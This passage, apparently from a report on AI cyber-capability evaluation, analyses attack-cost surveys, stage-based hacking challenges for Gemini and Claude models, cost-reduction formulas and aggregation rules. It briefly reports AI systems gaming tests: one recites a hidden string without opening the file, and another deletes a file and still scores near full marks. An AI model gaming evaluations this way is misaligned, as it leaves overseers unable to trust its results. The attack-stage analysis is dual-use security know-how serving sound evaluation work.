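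Delivery's share of the total also depends on whether the attacker can try again. If the victim never noticed the failures, the attacker could repeat the two-day delivery until it worked, which would take an average of twenty attempts, or 40 days. The whole attack would then take 138 days, and delivery would account for 29% of that time, well above the 10% line. A binding constraint does show up in the estimate if the attacker can get past it with more effort and the estimate includes the failed attempts.

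The survey is poorly suited to finding the other kind, where more spending doesn't help, because it covers thirteen high-impact attacks, all of which succeeded. If a stage defeats nineteen attackers out of twenty, the sample omits the nineteen failures, and the one success may make the stage look easy. A better sample would include failed attacks, though outsiders rarely learn much about them.

Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating each tactic's chance of success, given that the previous one succeeded. In the example above, delivery would stand out for its 5% success rate, however little work it took. But it is hard to tell from a success rate how much work a step takes, so an analyst who relied on success rates alone would miss most of the work a model could save on weaponization. The analyst needs to estimate both the success rate and the work for each stage.

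### How far to trust the estimates

The experts estimated the cost of attacks that other people had already described in detail. Repeating a known attack is easier than inventing it, because the attacker already knows which flaws to look for and doesn't have to try the ideas that failed. Stuxnet is an extreme case. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) that its great expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Computers don't generally hold that kind of knowledge, so collecting it takes human spies.

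Someone who starts with a published account of Stuxnet already has much of what the original attackers had to discover. The survey may therefore understate the cost of new attacks, especially at the reconnaissance and weaponization stages, where most of the discovery happens. This error would make the dollar figures too low, but it probably wouldn't change the ranking of the stages, since those two already account for the largest shares of the cost.

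A 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, offers a rough check on the survey's estimate for weaponization. It found that turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average. The survey's average for weaponization works out to about 21 weeks. If the experts counted exploit writing as part of that stage, about 18 weeks remain for finding flaws, building the malware and testing it. That is plausible for a group of attacks that includes Stuxnet, but the comparison is too loose to confirm the estimate.

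The Google survey also leaves out risk to the attacker, counting only time and money. Derbyshire (2022), in *Anticipating Adversary Cost*, studied offensive security professionals and concluded that attackers weigh all three. An attacker preparing malware at home is much less likely to be detected than one active inside the victim's network, so including risk would probably increase the weight of the later stages, which take little time and money according to the survey.

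All ten experts worked for Google, so they may share habits and assumptions, and averaging their estimates won't remove a mistake they all make. They also differ from most criminals in what they would build themselves. The malware that the Target thieves adapted sold for around $2,000, roughly what an expert on $500,000 a year earns in one working day. An expert who imagined writing it from scratch would have estimated a far higher cost. This error is especially likely for weaponization because criminals can buy so much of what that stage requires.

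The salary can also affect each stage's share of the total cost when an attacker spends money on equipment or services, because a high salary makes those purchases look small compared with the labour. For a criminal whose time is worth a tenth as much, the same purchase is ten times as large relative to labour. If labour is the only cost, the salary multiplies every stage equally and the shares stay the same.

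The small number of reviewers is probably a more serious weakness. For six of the thirteen attacks, the estimate began with one person. The nine experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and days of work are also open-ended. One of the nine seems to have overlooked the starting value supplied and gave an answer only a third as large. With nine experts, someone is likely to notice such a mistake, but it may go straight into the results when there is only one.

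The ranges that experts give don't fully solve this. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert's uncertainty followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Their experts were predicting the effects of AI, which is harder than estimating the cost of a past attack, so the Google experts may have done better. But the Google averages are single figures that don't show how much the experts disagreed.

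This disagreement matters most near the 10% line. A stage is a bottleneck at 11% of the cost but not at 9%, and one or two people can't estimate the cost of a past attack that precisely. Whether a stage crosses the line also depends on how many stages the attack is divided into. If the cost were spread evenly over the seven stages of the kill chain, each would take about 14%, so all seven would be bottlenecks with a 10% line and none would be with a 15% line. If the same cost were spread evenly over the 14 ATT&CK tactics that Murray and colleagues worked from, each would take about 7%, and the same attack would have no bottlenecks even with a 10% line.

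Every attack also has at least one bottleneck under the rule, because seven stages can't all take less than 10% of the total time. This is true even of an attack that a beginner could finish in an afternoon, where no stage takes long enough to hold anyone back. A sensible test would therefore use the number of days a stage takes as well as its percentage.

For now, the survey supports a rough ranking, with weaponization first and installation last. Rodriguez and colleagues propose using the estimates to examine qualitatively how stronger defences at one stage might change the economics of an attack. Better figures would require more reviewers for each case, including people from outside Google. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, lists capability bottleneck analysis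 among the projects the field should still take on.

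## Building tests for the stages that limit attackers

The cost survey suggests that weaponization and reconnaissance usually take the largest shares of an attacker's effort. To test whether a model could take over that work, an analyst needs a harmless task that requires the same skill. A whole stage is too varied to serve as one task, so the analyst must first identify the skill that makes the stage slow.

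### From a bottleneck to a task

Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which supplied Google DeepMind's challenges, has published a guide to this work, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025). Its example is an official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system and worries that software developers at critical infrastructure sites might use it for sabotage. These developers can already program and know their employer's network, so help with programming or researching the target would add little. They don't know how to get from one machine to the next while keeping the ability to run malicious code, so that is the skill to test. In the guide, the danger level is code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts.

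The guide gives two reasons besides bottlenecks for testing a skill. The skill may be the hardest part of the work, or it may let attackers operate on a much larger scale. The scale criterion covers throughput uplift, which an analyst could miss by looking only for stages where attackers get stuck.

Rodriguez and colleagues used three types of task. In exploitation challenges, the model has to find and use a flaw in a single machine, service, protocol or application. They kept the scope narrow so that the model couldn't get in another way, such as with a stolen password. In evasion challenges, the model has to complete an operation while security software monitors for intruders. Network simulations contain several connected machines and require a combination of skills.

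It is hard to isolate a single skill in a test. Gekker and colleagues give the example of finding software flaws. Instead of discovering a flaw, a model may remember it from its training data or, if it has internet access, look it up. Testers can prevent the lookup by cutting off internet access, but real attackers have that access.

Models have memorized the answers to some published challenges, which spoils them as tests. In one case that Gekker and colleagues cite, a model wrote out a file's contents, including the hidden string, without opening the file. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges. Keeping challenges secret doesn't prevent every kind of false success, though. In another test, an AI system that was supposed to reproduce a file's contents deleted the file, submitted nothing, and scored almost full marks.

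### Setting the difficulty

The 50 challenges have four difficulty levels. Strawman challenges check only that the model can follow simple instructions. Security practitioners with limited experience should be able to solve the easy challenges. Medium challenges take several steps, such as combining two flaws, and hard ones can be difficult for experienced practitioners. Experts assigned the levels using their own judgment and comparisons with public challenges.

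Irregular has tried to make such judgments more consistent. Its *Introducing SOLVE* describes a system in which an evaluator answers set questions about how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score stays close to that of the hardest component, so easy components can't offset a very difficult one.

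Irregular compared its scores with results for 16 challenges from a 2023 hacking competition. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how soon the first team did, both on a logarithmic scale. That is good agreement for a small sample. But version 0.5 of the system doesn't cover malware development or network simulations, so it helps least with the parts of an attack that existing tests already neglect.

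Testers can also time people on the same tasks. Competition times are a poor substitute, because teams choose which challenge to try first and some solutions need hours of computing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained cyber tests and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* (May 2026). Human times help testers estimate how much work a model could save, since a model that completes an eight-hour task might save an expert up to eight hours.

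Long tasks are the most informative about bottlenecks that take attackers a lot of work, but few people have the time to provide baselines for them. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human completion times for them. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so these tasks can't show how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

### Four measurements

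The framework asks for four measurements at each bottleneck:

- **Time to completion:** how quickly the model, or a person using it, finishes the task compared with a person or existing tools alone
- **Success rate:** how reliably the model completes the task
- **Expertise still needed:** how much skill the user must supply, judged for example by how complicated the instructions to the model have to be
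- **Scalability:** whether the model can repeat the task across many targets

Rodriguez and colleagues reported only success rates for the first model they tested. The difficulty levels indicate roughly how much expertise a task normally requires, but not how much a user would still need with the model's help. Success rates also leave out completion time, so a model that did a month's work in an hour would get the same score as one that took the whole month.

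The expertise a user needs can also change quickly, so a study of what novices can do with AI help can soon be badly out of date. In an earlier study by RAND, people with AI help did not do significantly better on a set of hacking challenges than people without it, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using two of Anthropic's 2026 models. The models solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

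### The first run

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues published results for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each attempt, the model had 30 interactions with the practice system and could run one command per interaction. An attempt succeeded if the hidden string appeared in a command, its output or the model's own text. The researchers ran 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge, and counted a challenge as solved even if the model succeeded only occasionally.

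Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both strawman challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. One version of the paper gives the total as 12, with six easy challenges solved and no hard ones, but its table of successes lists four easy and one hard. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't carry out a complete attack or significantly help with a high-impact one.

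Newer models have long surpassed this result. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Google DeepMind has also run the challenges on later Gemini models. The 2025 run still shows how much evaluators can learn about separate bottlenecks from a set of 50 challenges.

Rodriguez and colleagues reported each skill's success rate as a percentage, without counts. If every challenge belongs to exactly one skill, only one set of counts fits those percentages and adds up to 11 out of 50. The table's last column shows the exact 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of underlying success rates compatible with the count.

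| Skill | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Malware development | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 1 of 9 | 11.11% | 0.3% to 48% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 1 of 16 | 6.25% | 0.2% to 30% |

All four intervals overlap. Even the widest gap, between operational security and exploitation, would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the model were equally good at both, and it is the most extreme of six possible comparisons. Solving one more challenge in reconnaissance or exploitation would have doubled the model's success rate for that stage.

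The intervals also assume that the challenges are independent, but 18 of the 50 are variants of the other 32. The six solved evasion challenges, presumably the six operational security successes, come from two tasks, searching a large file system and encrypting one. They differ in which security software was running and whether the model could see its detection method. With one type of monitoring, the model succeeded in 44% to 50% of attempts when it could see the detection method and 5% to 10% when it couldn't. Always revealing the method would have made the model appear far more capable.

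It is also unclear which challenges count as malware development. None of the solved challenges in the paper's table has that label, so the three successes must include strawman challenges or differently labeled ones. If they include the two strawman challenges, most of the 30% comes from tests of whether the model can follow simple instructions.

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model was "moderately effective" at helping attackers keep their access without being detected. Two tasks and their variants are weak evidence for that. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the fact that these challenges don't usually need a long series of perfectly written commands. So the ranking may partly reflect task length rather than the model's skill at each stage.

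### How the model failed

Gemini 2.0 Flash often made simple mistakes in its commands, such as using the wrong option or inventing one. These mistakes add up over a long task. A model that gets each command right 95% of the time will complete five in a row without error about 77% of the time, but 30 in a row only about 21%. The model can correct a mistake after seeing the error message, but the correction uses one of its 30 interactions.

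It also struggled to plan. It tended to fall back on generic attacks, especially in the exploitation challenges, or to keep trying slight variations of an approach that had already failed.

These failures matter differently to an attacker. A competent person could correct a mistyped command in seconds, so a model that fails because of one when working alone might still save that person most of the work. A model that can't work out how to attack the system would be little help to someone who can't either. A pass-or-fail score treats both failures alike. Gekker and colleagues recommend pass-or-fail scoring when the danger is a model acting alone, and credit for completed sub-tasks when the danger is a model helping a person.

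### Anthropic's version

Anthropic also worked with Pattern Labs to test its Claude 4 models in 2025, but organised the challenges by hacking skill instead of by bottleneck. It gave a reason for including each category. For example, it included web applications because they offer the most opportunity for mass cybercrime, and because attackers lose little when an attempt fails, so even a moderate success rate could help them.

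One category tests whether a model can attack software on a remote server. Anthropic argued that a model without this skill is unlikely to carry out an attack or give an expert meaningful help. Repeated failure is therefore reassuring, while success shows only that the model has one necessary skill. Using a stage test this way is better than treating every solved challenge as a small increase in danger.

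Claude Opus 4, the stronger of the two models, solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. That is 31 of 58, or 53%. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* also reports 31 successes but gives the total as 48, which makes the rate 65%. Comparing headline percentages can therefore be misleading, even when the model and testing partnership are the same.

Irregular's account of how the models behaved is more informative than the total. On one web challenge that required several linked steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in under 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half. The older model could sometimes find the flaw but couldn't turn it into a complete attack. The new models still lost track of their plans after small setbacks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 found that a folder was missing, created it, and then abandoned the plan that needed it. Anthropic's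 *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) also lists difficulty keeping to a long plan after an unexpected obstacle as an important remaining weakness.

Anthropic's suite covers less of the attack chain than Google DeepMind's and has no separate category for evading detection or keeping access to a compromised system. Its advantage is that readers can tell what Anthropic thinks each result would mean.

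### Tools, retries and token budgets

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to get its best performance. Anthropic gave Claude a code editor, several terminal sessions and standard security tools, and counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 79% chance of solving a challenge. The rule is a fair measure only for an attacker who can practise in private or retry unnoticed.

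Testers also limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this limit understated what the models could do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and did the same on the sixth when the limit was removed.

Specialised tools can make an even larger difference. Anthropic described an experiment in which no language model tested completed an attack on its own against any of ten simulated networks, but models using a toolkit called Incalmo succeeded against nine.

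Gemini 2.0 Flash had basic tools, default settings and a limit of 30 commands, so its 11 successes are a lower bound on what it could do. A test meant to rule out danger should give the model the best tools and the largest budget that a plausible attacker would have.

### What the tests leave out

Google DeepMind (2025) described the framework as covering every phase of the attack chain. Each of the seven stages has at least three sample challenges, but some of the labels are doubtful. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues classify techniques such as using valid accounts and exploiting a public-facing application as weaponization. These are ways of getting into a system, whereas weaponization means preparing malicious code.

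Delivery has a more serious gap. Its four sample techniques include cross-site scripting and man-in-the-middle attacks, but none involves deceiving a person, even though phishing is one of the attacks in the basket and the Target thieves got in through infected emails. A model could become very good at fooling employees without solving any more of the challenges. Testing this safely would require volunteers or simulated employees, and it's hard to know how well either would predict the behaviour of busy employees. Meta, by contrast, has a separate threshold for large-scale fraud and scams, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

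The evasion challenges use security software, but no defender investigates alerts, changes passwords or disconnects machines. Anthropic has entered Claude in multi-day competitions. In some, Claude defends a network against people who adapt to what it does. These test defence, but they include the kind of opponent that the stage tests lack. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

Real targets are messier, too. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend including noisy data in tests, and Gekker and colleagues warn that even a misleading name in a program can greatly reduce a model's success. In a challenge, the model can also assume that a solution exists. An attacker may spend weeks examining a real system without knowing whether it has a usable flaw, and a challenge with a planted flaw leaves out that effort.

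Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a newer design that addresses this problem by testing models on real systems, with their own code and defences, in a controlled setting. Every attempt has the same starting point and goal, but the testers don't plant a route for the model to find. This makes the search more realistic while keeping the results comparable.

Short tests also can't show whether a model could keep an operation going. The Target breach lasted weeks, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash was allowed only 30 commands. AISI points out that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, and it uses simulated networks to see whether a model can combine them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies are now building harder tests of offensive operations. These tests may not stay hard for long. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios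 quotes, warns that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

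## Calculating how far a model lowers the cost of an attack

A test can show that a model is able to do some of an attacker's work. To work out what that is worth to the attacker, an analyst needs to know what each stage used to cost, how much of it the model can take over and what the model costs to use. The simplest way to combine them is:

> new cost = the sum over all stages of [old cost of the stage × (1 − fraction automated)] + the cost of running and supervising the AI

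The fraction automated is the share of a stage's cost that the attacker no longer pays. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $40,000 for writing an exploit. A model that automates three quarters of the exploit writing saves $30,000. If using the model costs $5,000, the attack now costs $75,000, a reduction by a factor of about 1.3.

### The stages left untouched

Computer engineers call this kind of calculation Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a program is limited by that part's share of the running time. If a part that takes 40% of the time becomes instantaneous, the other 60% remains, so the program runs only about 1.7 times as fast. Similarly, the stages of an attack that AI doesn't help with limit how far it can lower the total cost.

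Because of this limit, making one task far cheaper may barely reduce the cost of an attack. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), language models drew attack graphs, diagrams of the routes an attacker could take through a system, for five cybersecurity exercises. Human experts' work cost between $22.50 and $67.50 per exercise and the models' between 5 and 64 cents, which made the task 62 to 450 times cheaper. But the experts' costs assume a wage of $45 an hour, so they represent only 30 to 90 minutes of work. Reconnaissance took about five weeks in the average attack in Google DeepMind's survey, so saving 90 minutes would cut the cost of that stage by less than 1%.

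The table applies the formula to the survey's average cost shares, assuming the AI costs nothing. The published shares add up to 100.46%, so the calculations divide by that total.

| Work the AI takes over | Cut in total cost | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| All of weaponization | 36% | 1.6 |
| 90% of weaponization and reconnaissance | 49% | 2.0 |
| All of weaponization and reconnaissance | 55% | 2.2 |
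| All of the four costliest stages | 82% | 5.6 |
| All of the five costliest stages | 90% | 10.5 |
| 90% of every stage | 90% | 10.0 |

A tenfold cut matters because Google's cyber threshold in early 2025 referred to reducing the cost of high-impact attacks by an order of magnitude. Google's 2026 wording gives no cost figure. With these cost shares, a model that did all the reconnaissance and weaponization for free would still fall far short of a tenfold cut. Even automating 99% of the five most expensive stages would reduce the attack's cost only by a factor of 9.6.

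No single attack has these shares, though. Making weaponization free would typically cut the cost of the nine attacks in which it was a bottleneck by a factor of about 2, and the cost of the other four by a factor of at most 1.1. The average saving is still 36%, but the factor of 1.6 is not typical of either group.

SolarWinds is even further from the average. Actions on objectives apparently made up about 97% of its cost, so a model that did everything else for free would have saved only 3%. But a model that automated 93% of that stage would have made the attack ten times cheaper. An attack with most of its cost in one stage can therefore become ten times cheaper long before a typical attack does. Analysts should run the formula on each attack separately and look at the largest savings as well as the average.

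### What the AI costs

Computing time may be a very small part of the cost. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype that costs about $0.70 in computing per run at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5. At the survey's salary of $500,000, a Google expert costs about $1,900 per working day, which would pay for about 2,700 runs.

Token prices also change quickly. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that a million output tokens from OpenAI's o1 model cost $60 in January 2025, while the newer o3 cost $8 five months later. Total token use was also rising, so an attacker's bill may fall less than the price per token.

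Supervising a model can cost far more than running it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes a candidate report, which is only a suspicion that a flaw exists, from a vulnerability with a credible path to attack. Models can produce candidates cheaply, but getting from there to a working chain of exploits may also mean paying experts to check them. If a model flags 200 possible flaws and an expert needs half a day to check each one, the checking takes 100 days. A model that can test its own candidates removes much of this work, so Claude Mythos's ability to exploit the flaws it found matters more than the number it could list.

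### A solve rate is not a fraction automated

The fraction automated is the hardest number to obtain. Estimating it from the share of challenges a model solves leads to absurd results. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set and none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. If the model could automate the same share of every stage of an attack, the first result would imply that attacks become twelve times cheaper, and the second that the model saves attackers nothing. Google drew neither conclusion, and judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

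Estimates of an attacker's savings depend on what counts as solving a challenge. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and required only one success. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 22% or 24% of its challenges, depending on the version of the paper, but succeeded in only 16% of its attempts. The share of challenges solved is a better measure of savings when the attacker can retry unnoticed, such as when preparing an exploit in private. Inside the victim's network, the success rate on the first try matters more.

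Even a reliable success rate isn't enough to calculate how much work a model saves an attacker. Suppose a task takes the attacker *h* hours by hand. The attacker tries the model first, spends *c* hours instructing it and checking its work, and does the task by hand if the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so the fraction of time saved is *p* − *c*/*h*.

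At a 50% success rate, the attacker saves 40% of the work on a 40-hour task if checking takes four hours, but saves nothing on a two-hour task if checking takes one hour. The formula assumes that the attacker can recognise a failure and that failed attempts are worthless. A half-finished exploit might still help an expert, which would increase the saving, whereas an unnoticed mistake could ruin the attack.

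The fraction can also be negative. In Murray and colleagues' scenarios with attackers at the level of the most capable states, a language model simulating experts predicted that the AI tools of 2025 were more likely to hinder the attackers than help them, and might mislead them. This prediction comes only from a language model, but it is plausible. A highly skilled team works quickly without AI, so it has less time to save and may spend just as long checking the AI's output as a less skilled team would.

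The tests and the survey also divide an attacker's work differently. Google's challenges cover four skills (reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security), while the survey gives costs by stage. Attackers use tools at most stages, so an analyst would have to estimate how much of each stage consists of using tools before converting a tool usage score into money. Some of an attacker's work, such as choosing a victim or arranging payment, may not resemble any of the challenges.

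### What Google does instead

Google fills this gap with expert judgment. For its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it worked with specialists to estimate how much each stage of past attacks had cost and how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate. Google says it used this work to interpret the test results and estimate how effective its safeguards would be. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached the CCL.

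This is more sensible than putting a solve rate directly into the formula, because an expert can account for retries, checking and the parts of a stage that the challenges omit. But "foreseeably" refers to what AI might do in future, so someone still has to judge how close the model under test is to that. Google's footnote describing the procedure omits the percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether a given test result would imply a twofold or a tenfold saving.

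Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed a more mechanical method, a "cost differential score" that would combine all the measurements for a model, perhaps using averages weighted by how common or critical each attack or stage is. But they didn't calculate a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their heat map of possible savings has shading but no numbers.

The score would need a common unit, because the measurements include hours, success rates, the user's expertise and the number of targets. The unit could be money, which would allow a direct comparison with a tenfold cut in cost. A score without a unit could rank models, but it wouldn't show whether the top-ranked model had cut the cost of an attack tenfold or only by half.

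### Evasion saves little money

Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security, where it solved 40% of the challenges, compared with 11% for reconnaissance. Staying hidden matters mostly at the late stages, after the attacker has got in, but the survey found that reconnaissance and weaponization account for 55% of the average attack's cost. A model that eliminated the cost of installation and command and control would reduce the total by less than 10%. Including actions on objectives raises the maximum reduction to 27%, but much of the work at that stage is the theft or sabotage itself rather than staying hidden.

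This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that AI's potential to improve evasion and persistence is a "substantial, yet often underestimated, threat". If the danger of AI depends on how much it cuts attackers' costs, as Rodriguez and colleagues claim in their cost collapse argument, their own survey suggests that evasion is one of the less important areas to examine.

Part of the cost of evasion may fall under weaponization, because a developer can design malware to avoid detection before sending it to anyone. Rodriguez and colleagues mention this design work in their list of malware bottlenecks. A model that can do it could therefore save an attacker more than the late-stage figures indicate, but the survey doesn't show how much more.

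A better reason to worry about evasion is that it affects the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack costs $300,000 and one attempt in four stays hidden long enough to succeed. An attacker who keeps trying pays an average of $1.2 million per success. If a model raises the chance to one in two, the average falls to $600,000, the same saving as halving the cost of every stage. The formula would show no change, because each attempt still costs $300,000.

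Rodriguez and colleagues may well be right to emphasise evasion, but they need a measure of cost per success and more varied tests to show it.

### Benefits that a lower cost doesn't show

Attackers can also gain speed. The survey converts working days into dollars, so ten experts working for a week cost the same as one expert working for ten weeks. The extra time could decide whether a zero-day exploit still works, because the software's maker may fix the flaw in the meantime. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, including basic reverse engineering, though it still had more trouble with hard tasks.

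Amdahl's law applies to elapsed time too. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to open an email, however fast the model is. The Target thieves could copy a card only when a customer used it at a till.

Lower costs may also increase the number of attacks. Google DeepMind warns that cheaper attacks could happen on a greater scale. A criminal has a financial reason to attack when the chance of success multiplied by the payout exceeds the cost. If an attack costs $30,000 and has a 10% chance of success, it is worthwhile only against victims who would pay more than $300,000. If the cost falls to $3,000, it is worthwhile against anyone who would pay more than $30,000. The increase in attacks depends on how many more victims this adds and whether criminals have the time and nerve to go after them.

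*Ransomware 3.0* makes a similar argument. Average ransom payouts exceeded $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred a few prominent victims to many small ones. If AI removed the need for skilled staff, smaller victims could become profitable too. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) adds that attackers can afford large numbers of AI-driven attempts because they can run them in parallel.

The survey's cost shares are a poor guide to attacks on this scale because attackers can reuse their tools. Suppose that in a single attack, weaponization costs 36 units and the other stages cost 64. A gang that uses the same malware against ten victims pays for weaponization once and the other stages ten times, for a total of 676 units. Making weaponization free would save only 5% of that total, while halving the cost of the other stages would save 47%. To estimate throughput uplift, an analyst should therefore look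 at the work an attacker has to repeat for each victim, even if that work costs little in a single attack.

*Secrecy* can increase or decrease. An attacker who replaces five accomplices with a model has fewer people who might talk to the police. But a company that runs a model online can see what the attacker asks it, which is how Google could study attempts to misuse Gemini. Attackers can avoid this by running an openly available model on their own server, as the design in *Ransomware 3.0* allows. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two arrangements if they cost the same.

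The cost calculation also works poorly for people who could not attack before at any price, because they have no earlier cost to compare with. An analyst could use the price of hiring an expert instead, but many beginners wouldn't know a criminal expert or be able to trust one.

Murray and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring how many times larger the total expected harm becomes when attackers have AI. That measure can include new attackers, extra attempts, better odds of success and greater damage, as long as some attacks of the same kind already happen. For 2025 models, they estimated the largest increase for phishing by amateurs, who have little money to save. The drawback is that the measure requires an estimate of how many people will attack, which is the kind of question their human experts disagreed on most.

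## Combining stage results into one verdict

Stage tests produce a separate result for each part of an attack, but a developer has to make one decision about the model. An aggregation rule combines the results into a single score or verdict. The choice of rule can change which of two models looks more dangerous.

### One attack, seven rules

Suppose a thief wants a company's customer data and has to pass five stages. Without AI, the thief has a 90% chance of learning enough about the company, a 10% chance of getting into its network, an 80% chance of taking control of a machine there, a 50% chance of reaching the machine that holds the data, and a 90% chance of copying the data out. Each figure is the chance of passing that stage once the earlier ones have worked, so the chance of completing the attack is:

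> 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.032, or 3.2%

Now suppose the thief can use one of two AI models. Model A raises the chance of getting in to 50% and changes nothing else. The thief then succeeds 16.2% of the time, five times as often as before. Model B makes success certain at the other four stages but doesn't help with getting in. The thief then succeeds 10% of the time, about three times as often as before.

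The table shows the results of applying seven aggregation rules to the two models. Getting in and reaching the data are the key stages for the rules that use them, and either stage counts as relieved if the model at least doubles the chance of passing it.

| Aggregation rule | What it assumes | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Strength at one stage makes up for weakness at another | 64% | 72% | 82% |
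| Sum of costs | The attack will succeed, and only the amount of work varies | No saving | No saving | No saving |
| Product of chances | The attacker needs every stage and gets one try at each | 3.2% | 16.2% | 10% |
| Minimum | The hardest stage decides the outcome | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Any one key stage suffices | The attacker can already manage the rest | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| All key stages required | The attacker needs help with every one of them | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
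| Profile read by experts | Experts weigh the stages better than a formula would | Five separate figures | One large gain | Four gains, but getting in is as hard as before |

Averaging makes Model B look more dangerous because it improves four equally weighted stages, but even perfect performance at those stages doesn't help an attacker who can't get in. The share of hacking challenges a model solves is also an average, weighted by how many challenges the testers chose for each skill. Google DeepMind's set of 50 had 16 on exploitation and 9 on reconnaissance, so solving every exploitation challenge would raise a model's score almost twice as much as solving every reconnaissance challenge.

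The minimum and the product both rank Model A first, but the minimum is a poor guide to how likely the attack is to succeed. If each of the five stages had a 50% chance of success, the minimum would be 50%, the same as with Model A, but the attack would succeed only 3% of the time, about as often as without AI.

Whether help with one key stage is enough to make an attack possible depends on the attacker. A skilled gang may be able to do everything except break in, so it needs a model's help only with that stage. A beginner may need help with both key stages. For this reason, CSIS argues that the steps an attacker still has to complete matter as much as the AI's abilities.

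### Multiplying the stages

When an attacker must complete every stage, the product is the only one of these rules that gives the chance of success. Murray and colleagues use it, as does *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes minimum thresholds for all developers to share.

An analyst can therefore combine gains at separate stages by multiplying ratios rather than adding percentage points. Model B multiplies the chances at its four stages by 1.11, 1.25, 2 and 1.11, for a combined ratio of about 3.1. Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to calculate each part of an attack's share of the total increase. By that method, about 60% of Model B's improvement comes from reaching the data.

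Multiplying the stage probabilities also gives a more exact reason to concentrate on bottlenecks. Improving any stage by a given factor raises the overall chance of success by the same factor, but harder stages have more room to improve. Raising a stage's success rate from 10% to 100% would multiply the overall chance by ten, while raising it from 90% to 100% would increase the overall chance by only 11%.

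Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to a possible threshold for biological weapons. They would count a model's gains only at the stages that still hold attackers back. Models already score near the ceiling on questions about planning an attack. If gains in planning counted, a model could cross the threshold without making an attack much more likely.

Multiplying stage results gives the chance that a particular attack succeeds only if each number is the chance of passing a stage of that attack after completing the earlier ones. Solve rates don't measure this. Multiplying Gemini 2.0 Flash's solve rates for the four skills in Google DeepMind's first test gives about 1 in 1,200, which is little help in judging a real attack.

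Small errors also build up. If an analyst's estimates for seven stages are each a tenth too low, the product will be less than half the true figure. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the stages of taking over a company network and got 8.4%, but Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of that kind in six of ten attempts. They had borrowed the stage estimates from a ransomware scenario that was an imperfect match. But varying the estimates for the two most doubtful stages kept the product between about 5% and 12%, so those two stages can't explain the gap.

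### Repeated attempts

The 3.2% figure holds only if the thief gets one try at each stage. If the thief loses nothing by failing and nobody notices, a thief with a 10% chance of getting in can keep trying. The chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.9^20, or 12%, so a thief who tries up to 20 times gets in 88% of the time. Getting in, which looked like the main obstacle, is then easier than reaching the data.

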